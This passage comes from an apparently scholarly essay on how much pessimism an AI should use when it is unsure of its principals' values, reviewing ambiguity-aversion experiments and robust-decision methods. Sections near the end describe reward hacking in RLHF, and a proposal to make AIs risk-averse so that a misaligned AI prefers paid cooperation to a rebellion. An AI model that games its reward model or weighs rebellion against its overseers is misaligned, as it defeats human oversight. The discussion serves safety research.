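- room for any attitude to ambiguity
- *consequentialism*, which means that a choice depends only on what can still happen
- *dynamic consistency*, which means that people carry out the plan they thought best at the start

Expected utility satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency but rules out ambiguity aversion. The bettor who refuses the news violates dynamic consistency, and the one whose bet depends on money already spent violates consequentialism. Siniscalchi shares some of the misgivings about the second bettor but thinks the first is behaving sensibly.

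In his view the bettor doesn't dislike information. By refusing the offer she gives up some news but makes sure she carries out her plan, which in this example is worth more to her than the news. He compares her to someone who prefers an even chance of $10 or nothing to a certain $2. That person needn't enjoy risk, because the gamble pays more on average. If the bettor could bind herself to "black or yellow" before hearing the news, the news couldn't hurt her, since she could always ignore it.

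Siniscalchi also points out that the news in the original example is worthless even to someone who can keep to a plan, so he changes the bets to make it useful. Without the news, the bettor can choose only "red or yellow" or "black". With it, she can bet on black if the ball isn't yellow and on yellow if it is, which is worth $6.67 instead of $3.33. But she knows she will switch to red, so she expects only $3.33, the same as without the news.

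Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare an ambiguity-averse person with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. They think his precaution makes sense because he can't reason his addiction away, whereas she could adopt a better way of making decisions. Siniscalchi answers that she would do so if she disliked the results. This defence works for people but is harder to apply to an AI that has inherited its attitude from them. The AI's developer chose the attitude, so the principals are the ones who need to reflect on the consequences and accept them.

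An ambiguity-averse AI wouldn't necessarily avoid asking questions. Suppose the AI in the orchard example can ask the members what they want and get a conclusive answer. It would then build on the orchard if they want housing and on the car park if they treasure the trees, for an expected score of 94. A neutral AI expects 80 without asking, so it would give up as many as 14 points to ask. With an α of 0.56 and a δ of 0.40, the AI values asking at about 40 points, because the answer removes the ambiguity as well as improving the decision. A maximin AI values asking at zero, because the worst case after asking is 40, which it can already get by building on the car park.

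So the behaviour that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe arises only when a partial answer makes the AI's choice more ambiguous, as the news about the yellow ball does. An AI could also bind itself to a plan more reliably than most people can, but it would then have to carry out actions it no longer ranks first, which its developers might find alarming.

### When any single probability is arbitrary

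A neutral AI needs a probability for every value hypothesis, but Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, argue that it can be irrational to supply one. They imagine a public talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, when you have no idea whether these are enzymes, ancient grammatical structures or something in algebra.

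Fifty-fifty odds soon become hard to justify, even though they look modest. Cydophines might be a kind of abordite, abordites might be a kind of cydophine, the two might never overlap, or they might overlap only in part. It isn't clear whether each possibility should get a quarter, or how probable it is that cydophines are red, if they even have a colour. Any answer can be made consistent with Savage's axioms, but Gilboa and colleagues think it would still be irrational to pick a number and insist on it.

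Gilboa and colleagues distinguish coherence from justification. Someone who remains certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. We call the belief irrational because it conflicts with the evidence. They think a belief with no evidence behind it is also defective, and that a reasonable person may have to give up some coherence to avoid pretending to know more than they do.

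The stakes are higher in their other examples. A health official has to decide whether to give babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with no reliable figures for either. A government has to decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree. If a probability of 90% would favour war and 20% would favour peace, choosing 90% arbitrarily is a poor justification for going to war. They say people commonly either keep to a default, such as peace, unless there is a good reason to depart from it, or prepare for the worst case. Keeping to a default can preserve the status quo for no reason, and preparing for the worst case violates the sure-thing principle. They concede that neither approach is perfectly rational, but they think some decisions have no perfectly rational answer.

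Value hypotheses seem especially open to this criticism. Gilboa and colleagues find Savage's axioms more convincing when a situation has a natural list of possibilities, such as the three colours in an urn, than when an analyst has to construct one. A modeller constructed the list that includes "The members treasure the orchard", and another modeller might have divided the possibilities differently and reached different probabilities.

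However, an arbitrary probability does harm only if another reasonable one would change the decision. The neutral AI builds on the orchard whenever it gives the orchard hypothesis a probability below 0.3. If the reasonable estimates run from 0.03 to 0.2, it builds whichever one it uses. A neutral AI could check this before acting and ask for help when reasonable estimates would lead to different decisions.

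The argument also offers limited support for copying people's attitudes to ambiguity. It is a reason to allow δ above zero, but it doesn't supply a value for α, and neither a default nor a worst-case rule requires measuring how people bet. The range of "reasonable" probabilities may be as arbitrary as a single figure.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories fail to explain the Ellsberg choices as rational responses to ambiguity. But he thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and that robust choices depend on their context in ways that legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. If he is right, an AI could have good reason to depart from strict neutrality, but it still shouldn't copy people's preference for urns with known contents.

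### A rule of thumb or an error in arithmetic?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that ambiguity aversion is the mistake of carrying a good habit into the wrong setting. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet with unclear odds may have rigged it, so it is wise to refuse. The same habit serves no purpose in an experiment with an urn that nobody has rigged. An AI that is unsure of its principals' values is usually in a situation more like the experiment, since the members of the cooperative aren't trying to trick it, though a member might sometimes exaggerate their love of the orchard to get their way.

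Ambiguity aversion may also come from trouble combining probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an urn contains 100 red balls or 100 black ones. A bet on red is a *compound lottery*, meaning a lottery over lotteries, and it wins with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Someone who combines the probabilities this way has *reduced* the lottery and should be indifferent between the coin urn and an urn with 50 balls of each colour. If the people who dislike unknown odds also dislike the coin urn, their ambiguity aversion may come from a failure to reduce lotteries. Berger and Bosetti (2016) explain in *Ellsberg re-revisited* that, for anyone who regards this failure as irrational, such a link weakens the claim that ambiguity aversion should guide policy.

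The economist Yoram Halevy reported such a link in 2007. His subjects valued bets on urns, including one like the coin urn, and their attitudes to compound lotteries were closely associated with their attitudes to ambiguity. On average, though, they preferred compound lotteries to ambiguous bets, so a dislike of compounding can't account for all of their ambiguity aversion.

Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found a weaker association in 2015. Some of their more mathematically sophisticated subjects reduced compound lotteries correctly but were still not neutral about ambiguity. In an experiment with adolescents, Sasha Prokosheva found that those with better arithmetic scores were more likely to reduce compound lotteries but no more likely to be neutral about ambiguity. These results suggest that reducing compound lotteries and being neutral about ambiguity involve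 different abilities or attitudes.

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, ran the test on people who deal with ambiguity for a living. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015 they interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries, including 43 climate negotiators. Each participant compared an urn containing 50 red and 50 black balls with three others, and could choose the colour to bet on or say that they were indifferent between the urns:

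- The *coin urn* was all red or all black, depending on a fair coin.
- The *experts' urn* had unknown contents. One expert was sure that it was all red and another, equally well qualified, was sure that it was all black.
- The *unknown urn* held 100 balls in an unknown mixture, as in Ellsberg's original example.

A correct bet paid €50, but only one participant in 50 played for real money. Berger and Bosetti repeated the experiment with 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan. Every student had one choice played for real, and a correct bet paid €15.

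| | Policymakers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the 50–50 urn to the unknown urn | 46 of 80 | 133 of 189 |
| Of those, indifferent between the 50–50 urn and the coin urn | 22 of 46 | 93 of 133 |
| Of those, preferred the 50–50 urn to the experts' urn | 34 of 46 | 98 of 133 |

Nearly half of the ambiguity-averse policymakers, and 70% of the ambiguity-averse students, treated the coin urn correctly, so a failure to combine two simple probabilities can't explain their dislike of the unknown urn. Attitudes to the experts' urn predicted attitudes to the unknown urn much better. Policymakers who were indifferent between the experts' urn and the 50–50 urn had about 20 times the odds of being neutral about the unknown urn, compared with those who weren't indifferent. For the coin urn the ratio was about 8, and the association was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included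 both urns.

The experts' urn is also the closest of the three to an AI's situation, because two experts describe it confidently and there is no agreed way to weigh their accounts. Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects disliked it, although a neutral person with no reason to favour either expert would treat it as fifty-fifty.

The arithmetic explanation is partly right. The other 24 ambiguity-averse policymakers treated the coin urn differently from the 50–50 urn, even though Berger and Bosetti had made the calculation as easy as they could. The policymakers' country of origin and quantitative skills affected how they treated the coin urn but not the unknown one. An AI that learned from policymakers' bets might therefore pick up errors from some and a more considered attitude from others, and it couldn't tell which was which from the bets on the unknown urn.

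Doing the arithmetic correctly doesn't show that someone's aversion to ambiguity is a value, either. A person could reduce every compound lottery correctly and still be applying the habit that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe. The experiment is strong evidence against explaining the aversion as an arithmetic error, but it doesn't test whether the aversion comes from that habit.

### Can people be argued out of it?

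People often abandon a mistake when somebody explains it to them. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) examined whether subjects with different attitudes to ambiguity could persuade one another. Without an incentive to persuade, talking had no effect on their choices. With one, neutral subjects were better at persuading people who sought ambiguity or chose incoherently. They also persuaded some ambiguity-averse subjects, but with less success.

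This gives neutrality some support, because it seems easier to argue for and a developer might reasonably prefer an attitude that survives discussion. But the ambiguity-averse subjects were the hardest to move, which we wouldn't expect if their attitude were a simple mistake. Berger and Bosetti describe a relevant distinction from the theoretical literature. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince that person that it is wrong. Neutrality did better by the first standard, but some people's aversion may have met the second.

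Charness and colleagues also found that a large majority of their subjects were neutral to begin with and few were ambiguity-averse, whereas most of Berger and Bosetti's subjects were averse. Both teams let people choose what to bet on, so suspicion that the organisers had rigged one colour probably doesn't explain the difference. If Charness and colleagues' subjects were typical, copying people's attitudes would usually produce a neutral AI, and much of the dispute would disappear.

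### What happens when people learn more

Researchers often separate two ways people depart from neutrality. *Pessimism* lowers the value people place on bets both for and against an event. *Likelihood insensitivity* makes people treat all ambiguous events too much like fifty-fifty chances, so they overweight rare events and underweight likely ones. Either could be a mistake even if the other is not.

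*Learning under ambiguity* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) measured how both respond to information. In the experiment, 64 finance students set selling prices for options on companies newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. An option paid €20 if the share price moved in a specified way on the 21st day of trading, such as rising by more than 0.5%. The students didn't know which companies these were. They saw no earlier returns for one company, the first five days of returns for another, and the first 20 days for a third.

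Adding up the prices reveals the two attitudes. Suppose a student values an option on a rise at 40% of the prize, one on a small change at 35%, one on a fall at 40%, and one that pays for either a rise or a small change at 60%. (These figures are made up, and assume that the student values each euro equally.) This combined option and the option on a fall cover every possibility, and their values add up to 100%, so the student isn't pessimistic. But the separate options on a rise and a small change add up to 75%, which is 15 points more than the combined option, so the student is overvaluing the narrower events. In Baillon and colleagues' model, this excess corresponds to an insensitivity of 0.30.

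Median insensitivity fell from 0.32 with no information to 0.19 with a month of returns, but a week of returns made no clear difference. Pessimism was near zero throughout, and if anything the students were slightly optimistic. More information reduced neither pessimism nor optimism. Each student's level of pessimism was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.68 between the no-information and one-month conditions, compared with only 0.28 for insensitivity.

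An attitude that stays stable when people get new evidence looks more like a taste than a confusion. Together with the results from Paris, this makes ambiguity aversion hard to dismiss as a simple mistake. For many people it isn't an error in arithmetic, it can persist after they hear arguments against it, and the bad consequences that Al-Najjar and Weinstein derive from it are small at typical values. But it could still be a habit that people apply too widely, and none of these experiments shows that people want others to act on it for them. The finance students were also slightly optimistic on average, so they are a limited guide to how people with a strong aversion would respond to information.

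These results also complicate any plan to copy α. The insensitivity index is the same quantity as δ in the scoring rule, and the pessimism index equals δ × (2α − 1). If pessimism stays the same while δ falls, α has to move further from ½. That seems to have happened in one of Baillon and colleagues' statistical models, where α fell from 0.39 with no information to about 0.23 after a month, mainly because δ had roughly halved. The drop was much smaller, and not statistically significant, when the analysis included choices that broke a basic rule of consistency. A developer who measured α in one setting and used it where people knew more could get those people's attitude wrong even if their pessimism hadn't changed.

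### Insensitivity and mental noise

Insensitivity looks more like a mistake, but the fact that it falls as people learn more doesn't prove that it is one. People who know little about a company have good reason to distrust their probabilities, and less reason after seeing a month of its returns. Baillon and colleagues note that when insensitivity is positive, their model has two mathematically equivalent readings. Either people don't respond enough to differences in likelihood, or they consider a range of probabilities that narrows as they learn.

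Choices with known odds help to separate these readings, because nobody needs to distrust the probability of a fair coin. People are insensitive to changes in likelihood even when the odds are known, though usually less so than under ambiguity, so at least part of the pattern must come from something other than poor evidence.

Recent work attributes much of ambiguity aversion to the difficulty of the task. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how sure they were that their decisions were best for them. Those who were less sure responded less to differences in probability, under both known and ambiguous odds. Enke and Graeber's explanation is that people who can't work out exactly what a bet is worth to them fall back towards a middling answer.

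In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea had people value lotteries and also "mirrors", which look like lotteries but pay their average value for certain. People made similar errors with both, even though mirrors involve no risk. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues replied in 2025 that most of the subjects had made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and that those who made none valued the mirrors much more accurately but still gave distorted values for the lotteries. Oprea's result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared, and it bears on ambiguity only indirectly because his lotteries had known odds.

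The case for correcting insensitivity doesn't depend on settling that dispute. If insensitivity comes from mental effort, an AI that can do the calculation has no reason to imitate it. If it comes from distrust of weak evidence, the AI should respond to its own evidence about its principals' values, which may be much better or worse than a student's evidence about an unnamed company. Copying the human figure could lead to bad decisions. With a δ of 0.40 and an α of ½, an AI comparing the orchard plan with the car park would treat a 1% chance that the members treasure the trees as if it were nearly 21%.

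## The case for deriving the weight from stakes and reliability

A developer who rejects the human figure can still make an AI pessimistic rather than neutral. Pessimism can be a design setting, like the safety margin in a bridge. Engineers choose that margin by considering how wrong their load estimates could be and how much harm a collapse would do. They don't need to know how the people who cross the bridge feel about uncertainty. On this view, a developer should judge a pessimism weight by the harm it prevents and the benefits lost by using it.

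*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that detects an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner needs much less caution. One person might own both machines, so the owner's attitude to ambiguity can't explain why the car should be more cautious.

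A neutral AI would also be more careful with the car, though, because a crash would be far worse than a scuffed carpet. High stakes justify extra weight on the worst case only if the probabilities are also unreliable. If they are, the AI may underestimate the chance of a bad hypothesis, and that mistake does more damage when the hypothesis is worse.

### What caution costs and what it saves

In the orchard example, building on the car park scores 60 points less than building on the orchard if the members want housing, and 140 points more if they treasure the trees. Suppose an AI faces 100 decisions like this one and always chooses the cautious option. If the bad hypothesis is true in 10 of them, as the AI's own probabilities imply, it loses 90 × 60 = 5,400 points through caution and gains only 10 × 140 = 1,400. If the bad hypothesis is true in 40 of them, it loses 3,600 points and gains 5,600.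 The losses and gains are equal when the bad hypothesis is true in 30 of the 100 cases.

A developer could work out the right weight from a track record. When δ is 0.4, the AI acts as though the orchard hypothesis had a probability of 0.06 + 0.4α. If hypotheses the AI considered 10% likely had turned out to be true 22% of the time, an α of 0.40 would correct the error exactly. But the developer could instead change the AI's 10% to 22% and leave the AI neutral. A separate pessimism weight is useful mainly when there is no track record to correct the probabilities with, which will be common for values. Researchers have developed several ways to choose the amount of pessimism without a track record.

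### Trading the average against the tail

Brown and colleagues' method, known as BROIL, is for an AI that learns what to do from demonstrations. Many different goals could explain the same demonstrations, so the AI is left with a range of reward hypotheses, which are much like value hypotheses. It chooses between policies, or ways of behaving, as follows:

1. It draws a large sample of hypotheses, in which the more probable ones appear more often.
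2. It scores each policy under every hypothesis in the sample.
3. It averages all of a policy's scores to get the expected value.
4. It averages only the policy's lowest scores, such as the worst 5%. This average is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

The orchard hypothesis has a probability of 10%, so it is true in all of the worst 5% of cases for Action A, which builds on the orchard. The CVaR of A is therefore −100, and the AI builds there only if λ is above 0.78. If the tail is the worst 20%, the members want housing in half of those cases, so the CVaR rises to 0 and the AI builds on the orchard if λ is above 0.5. This method is like using the scoring rule with α set to 1, 1 − λ in place of δ, and the average of a bad tail in place of the single worst case. Averaging the tail helps in practice because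 a disastrous hypothesis with a one-in-a-million chance barely affects the average of the worst 5%.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory that decides, at each of four stages in a machine's ageing, whether to replace its parts. Not replacing them costs little on average but could cost a great deal, especially when the machine is old. An AI that maximised expected value never replaced any parts. One that considered only the worst 1% of cases always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the two stages before it. An AI set between these extremes could avoid much of the worst damage with a small loss in average performance.

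In another test, the AI had to find its way out of a grid of white and red cells after watching a demonstrator cross only white ones. Under complete pessimism (λ = 0), its route depended on what it counted as a bad result. When it used its total score, it took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might lower its score too and a short route limited the loss. When it used its score relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells entirely. A measured α would therefore settle only how pessimistic the AI should be, and a developer would still have to choose what it should be pessimistic about.

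Brown and colleagues chose not to copy the demonstrator's caution because they want an AI that may be safer than the person it learns from. But they sometimes describe λ as reflecting the user's tolerance for risk and sometimes as reflecting the needs of the application. These could conflict, for example if a reckless driver buys a self-driving car. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up, extends the method to tasks with continuous movement and keeps the same λ.

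### Keeping enough hypotheses to respect precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, control pessimism by changing how many hypotheses the AI considers. Their AI has a set of *world-models*, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will receive if it acts in a certain way. A world-model can include an account of what people want, because that affects the reward. The AI also has a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. At each step:

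1. The AI updates the probability of every world-model using everything it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a setting β, such as 95%.
3. It rates each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and finds the plan with the highest rating.
4. It picks a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates the reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if this beats its own plan's rating by more than a random margin, or if that rating is zero, the lowest possible.

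If we leave the mentor aside, an AI with β below 0.9 would consider only the housing hypothesis and build on the orchard. With β at 0.9 or above, it would also consider the orchard hypothesis and build on the car park. In effect, α is always 1, and β determines which worst cases the AI considers.

Cohen and Hutter prove a limit on the chance that the AI will ever be the first to cause a particular event. For any event, consider a "doom" model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, this model and the true one make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the doom model stays among those the AI considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The AI then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The chance that it ever causes the event for the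 first time is at most:

**(1 − β) ÷ (initial probability of the doom model)**

The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, provided the AI's set of models is rich enough to include one that can detect it. This is a strong guarantee, but it can require extreme pessimism. If the doom model starts with a probability of one in a million, a β of 95% guarantees nothing. To keep the chance of the event below 1%, β has to be 99.999999%. The designers can lower the β they need by letting the mentor act alone for a while first, because the doom model becomes more probable as the true model does.

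The guarantee also covers events that people would welcome. An AI with a very high β would be as reluctant to build the cooperative's first flats on the car park as on the orchard, if nobody had built on either. This is less of a problem with a mentor, who can do new things that the AI can learn from. Cohen and Hutter prove that the AI eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they can't say how long this takes. Their AI also needs far too much computation to run except in very simple settings. They cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003 in which a simpler and more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

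### Which rivals can the evidence rule out?

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent choose a degree of pessimism based on how much evidence is available. One application concerns why shares have earned much more than safe bonds. A standard type of model could explain the gap only if investors were implausibly averse to risk, with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or more. The economist Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such high figures in people's investments or insurance. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, argued that the number could instead reflect investors' doubts about their model of the economy. They chose the number by "model detection instead of risk-aversion experiments", so their method is a direct alternative to measuring attitudes.

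QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture based on the paper, explains the steps:

1. Start with the best available model and a provisional strength of doubt.
2. Find the worst-case model that this strength of doubt allows.
3. Imagine that a statistician receives data from one of the two models, in the quantity that really exists, and has to decide which model produced them.
4. Calculate how often the statistician would choose wrongly, averaging over the two possibilities. This is the *detection-error probability*.
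5. Adjust the strength of doubt until this probability reaches the chosen level.

A detection-error probability near 50% means the data can hardly distinguish the models, so the worst case is hard to dismiss. If the probability is near zero, the data would almost certainly have shown the worst case to be false.

An AI could apply the same test to values. Suppose its main hypothesis implies that members favour housing over greenery in 70% of everyday choices, such as how to spend the maintenance budget, and a rival hypothesis implies 60%. After 25 choices, a statistician would mistake one for the other about 30% of the time. This falls to about 15% after 100 choices and 2% after 400. If the developer sets the limit at 20%, the AI has to guard against the rival after 25 choices but not after 100. The AI would become less cautious as it learned more about its principals, regardless of how they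 behaved when betting on urns.

The test also handles plentiful but irrelevant evidence well. A million messages about the wording of emails would leave the detection-error probability for the orchard at 50%, so the AI would still guard against being wrong about it. But the messages would also not rule out a hypothesis that the members want the orchard covered in marble. Economists usually avoid this problem by considering only rivals close to one main model, but this may exclude the errors that matter most. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts a 2003 objection by Levin and Williams, who thought the resulting robustness might be "somewhat illusory" because policymakers are unsure about much more than small departures from one model.

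Someone still has to choose the acceptable detection-error probability, and economists don't agree on one. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) uses a minimum of 20%, following earlier work, while *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) gives 1% and 5% as examples. A lower minimum allows rival models that are easier to rule out with the data, so it produces more pessimism. In one of QuantEcon's models, with 235 quarters of data, detection-error probabilities of 20%, 5% and 1% correspond to risk-aversion coefficients of about 23, 44 and 62.

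Hansen and Sargent don't claim that statistics can replace attitudes entirely. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, they use detection-error probabilities to "discipline" the amount of robustness, which leaves some room for choice. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, they use statistical tools to limit the uncertainty a decision-maker considers, but treat the dislike of that uncertainty as a separate input.

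### Leaving the weight to policy

Another option is to have public officials choose α. The law professor Daniel Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, an abridged version of a 2011 article, proposes an "α-precautionary principle" for threats whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Officials would answer three questions:

- What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
- What is the worst outcome worth considering?
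- How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

The answer to the last question is α. Farber wants officials to make this judgement openly, not leave it hidden in experts' technical analysis. A central body such as the White House budget office could publish standard values of α, test how much the results depend on them, and review any agency that departs from them. AI developers could follow a similar arrangement, with a regulator publishing a standard α for each kind of decision.

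Farber shows that α, the weight on the worst case, sometimes hardly matters. He takes the worst result of climate change to be the collapse of the world economy, a loss of $1,000 trillion, and supposes that the best is a benefit of $1 trillion. Even if α is only 0.01, doing nothing has a cost of 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion. (The estimate he cites for the value of world consumption is ten times higher, which would make the cost about $99 trillion.) On his figures, doing nothing has a net cost for any α above about 0.001, so no plausible survey of attitudes to ambiguity would change the conclusion that it is worth paying something to avoid the danger.

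Nanotechnology is different because it could bring enormous benefits as well as serious harm. Farber thinks his principle would probably allow research to continue while supporting safety studies and limits on public exposure. He doesn't give figures, but α clearly matters more when the best and worst cases are closer in size. This suggests that a measured human attitude would have little effect on an AI's decisions when there is one overwhelming danger, unless the AI was very optimistic, and more effect on decisions like the one about the orchard.

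### An attitude chosen for its effects

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about risk. It recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that they would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is to protect people from an AI that turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. If that AI were risk-averse, it might accept a small, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

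Forethought's main example is an AI for which extra money quickly loses its value. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it almost unlimited wealth, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. An offer worth about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Few people would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of ruling the universe, but Forethought argues that an AI's attitude to risk "need not seem sensible to us", because the attitude matters only for how it makes the AI behave.

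Even here, more caution isn't always safer. If the AI in the example can also steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, it still prefers to cooperate. An AI with ten times its coefficient of risk aversion would steal the $10, because it would value certainty more than a larger payment. An AI with one ten-thousandth of the original coefficient would still cooperate, but for about $3.94 million. The range of useful attitudes is therefore wide, and a developer could aim for the middle of it without measuring anyone's attitude to risk.

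This proposal concerns risk over the AI's own resources, not ambiguity about what people value. An AI could have the recommended attitude to money and still be neutral about value hypotheses. The proposal supports the design view only as an example of choosing an attitude for its consequences. Forethought thinks risk aversion helps explain why people rarely try to take over the world, but it uses this as evidence that the attitude works and doesn't suggest that AIs should match the human level.

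### Pessimism about learned reward models

Developers already face a version of this choice when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

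Reward hacking is a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on how people feel about ambiguity. If a system searches through thousands of answers for the one with the highest score, it is likely to find one whose score is higher than it deserves. An AI that searches through plans for the cooperative could make the same mistake, and the danger grows with the number of plans it considers.

One remedy is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest estimate from a group of models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses a similar rule that uses the lowest reward within a single model's statistical margin of error.

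Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that average and worst-case scoring are the two ends of one scale. If *r* is the reward and *k* is a positive setting, the cautious score is:

**−k × log(average of e^(−r/k))**

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 10 points and the other two give it none. The plain average is 8. The cautious score is about 7.6 when *k* is 20, 5.9 when it is 5, and 1.6 when it is 1. As *k* approaches zero, the score approaches the worst case, 0. A popular shortcut subtracts a penalty from the average based on how widely the scores vary. It gives similar results when *k* is large, but when *k* is 1 it gives about −0.9, lower than any of the models' scores.

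Hahami and colleagues also avoid tuning *k* separately by giving it the same value as an existing training setting, which limits how far the language model can move from its original behaviour. But they say they do this for simplicity, since the two settings have different purposes. A developer could multiply the number by a factor that reflects the "desired degree of pessimism", but the formula doesn't determine that factor.

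Extreme caution can also make these systems worse. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that worst-case scoring can do worse than averaging when there are too few reward models or the models make similar mistakes. Using the lowest score offers little protection if every model shares the same error.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of conservatism, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour during early training. They trained a language model at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version further to score well with a group of reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31.1 at the lowest level to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. They conclude that conservatism should be "calibrated, not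 maximal".

This is weak evidence about pessimism over values, because their conservatism isn't a weight on the worst case. Three results would also fall in this order by chance one time in six. They suggest that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, but their measure of variety hardly differed between the three versions. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning that a precaution at one stage of training can cause trouble at a later one. To use their formula for the best level of conservatism, someone also has to choose how much good early training matters relative to the danger of hacking.

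### Who chooses the tolerance?

All these methods leave a similar choice open:

| Method | What the method works out | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | the average and tail results at each setting | λ and the length of the tail |
| Cohen and Hutter | a limit on the chance of causing an unprecedented event | the acceptable chance |
| *Doubts or Variability?* | how easily data would expose a worst-case rival | the acceptable detection-error probability |
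| Farber | the weighted cost of a policy | α and the plausible extremes |
| Hahami and colleagues | a scale from the average to the worst case | the degree of pessimism |

Each choice in the last column depends on how much danger somebody is willing to accept. A supporter of copying can fairly say that this tolerance is itself a human attitude. It may even be less well supported than a measured α, since a limit of 5% is often just a convention, while Dimmock and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 at least describes how people behaved.

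However, people can set a tolerance for a particular decision after seeing what it would mean. The members of the cooperative might tell the AI not to build on the orchard unless the chance that they treasure it is clearly below one in 20. The AI's range for this chance runs from 6% to 46%, so it would have to use the car park or ask the members again. An AI with the average American α would build on the orchard. The members' bets and instructions could therefore lead to opposite decisions. The instruction seems to be the better guide, because it is about the orchard and the members can reconsider it if they dislike the results.

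A tolerance can also take account of people who aren't the AI's principals. The owner of a self-driving car may be happy to gamble on an unfamiliar object in the road, but the passengers in the next car haven't agreed to that gamble. The case for copying gives the owner a claim to an AI that shares their attitude, but that claim is a poor reason to endanger other people. A regulator's limit seems more appropriate here than any individual's α, although it too is a human judgement.

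Measured attitudes could still help set a tolerance that nobody has stated. Farber suggests in a footnote that evidence about how individuals handle ambiguity, and officials' own experience over time, might narrow the range of reasonable values for α. A developer with millions of users can't ask each of them about every possible mistake, so a measured attitude might be a better starting point than a conventional 5%.

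## How attitudes to ambiguity are measured

To use people's attitude to ambiguity, even as a starting point, a developer needs a number for it. Economists infer one from people's choices. A widely used method compares two bets on the same prize, one with a known chance of winning and one that depends on an ambiguous event. The known chance at which a person finds the two bets equally good is that person's *matching probability*.

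### Finding a matching probability

In their American survey, Dimmock and colleagues used boxes instead of urns. Box K (for "known") held 50 purple balls and 50 orange ones. Box U (for "unknown") also held 100 purple and orange balls, but respondents weren't told the mixture. Drawing a purple ball won $15. The questions went as follows:

1. The respondent chose Box K, Box U or "indifferent".
2. For those who chose Box K, the next question lowered its chance of winning to 25%. For those who chose Box U, it raised Box K's chance to 75%.
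3. This continued for up to four rounds, and each answer narrowed the range in which the matching probability could lie.

Suppose a respondent is indifferent between the two boxes when Box K offers a 30% chance. She is averse to ambiguity, because she treats the unknown box as no better than a 30% chance even though she has no reason to expect fewer purple balls than orange ones. Dimmock and colleagues used a series of simple choices to find this probability because earlier studies had found that method more reliable than asking people to name it directly.

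The method doesn't require measuring the respondent's attitude to risk, because both boxes offer the same prize. Let *u* be the value to her of winning $15, and let winning nothing have a value of zero. If she treats Box U as a 30% chance of winning, it is worth 0.3 × *u* to her. Box K with a chance *m* of winning is worth *m* × *u*. The two boxes are worth the same to her when *m* is 0.3, whatever the value of *u*.

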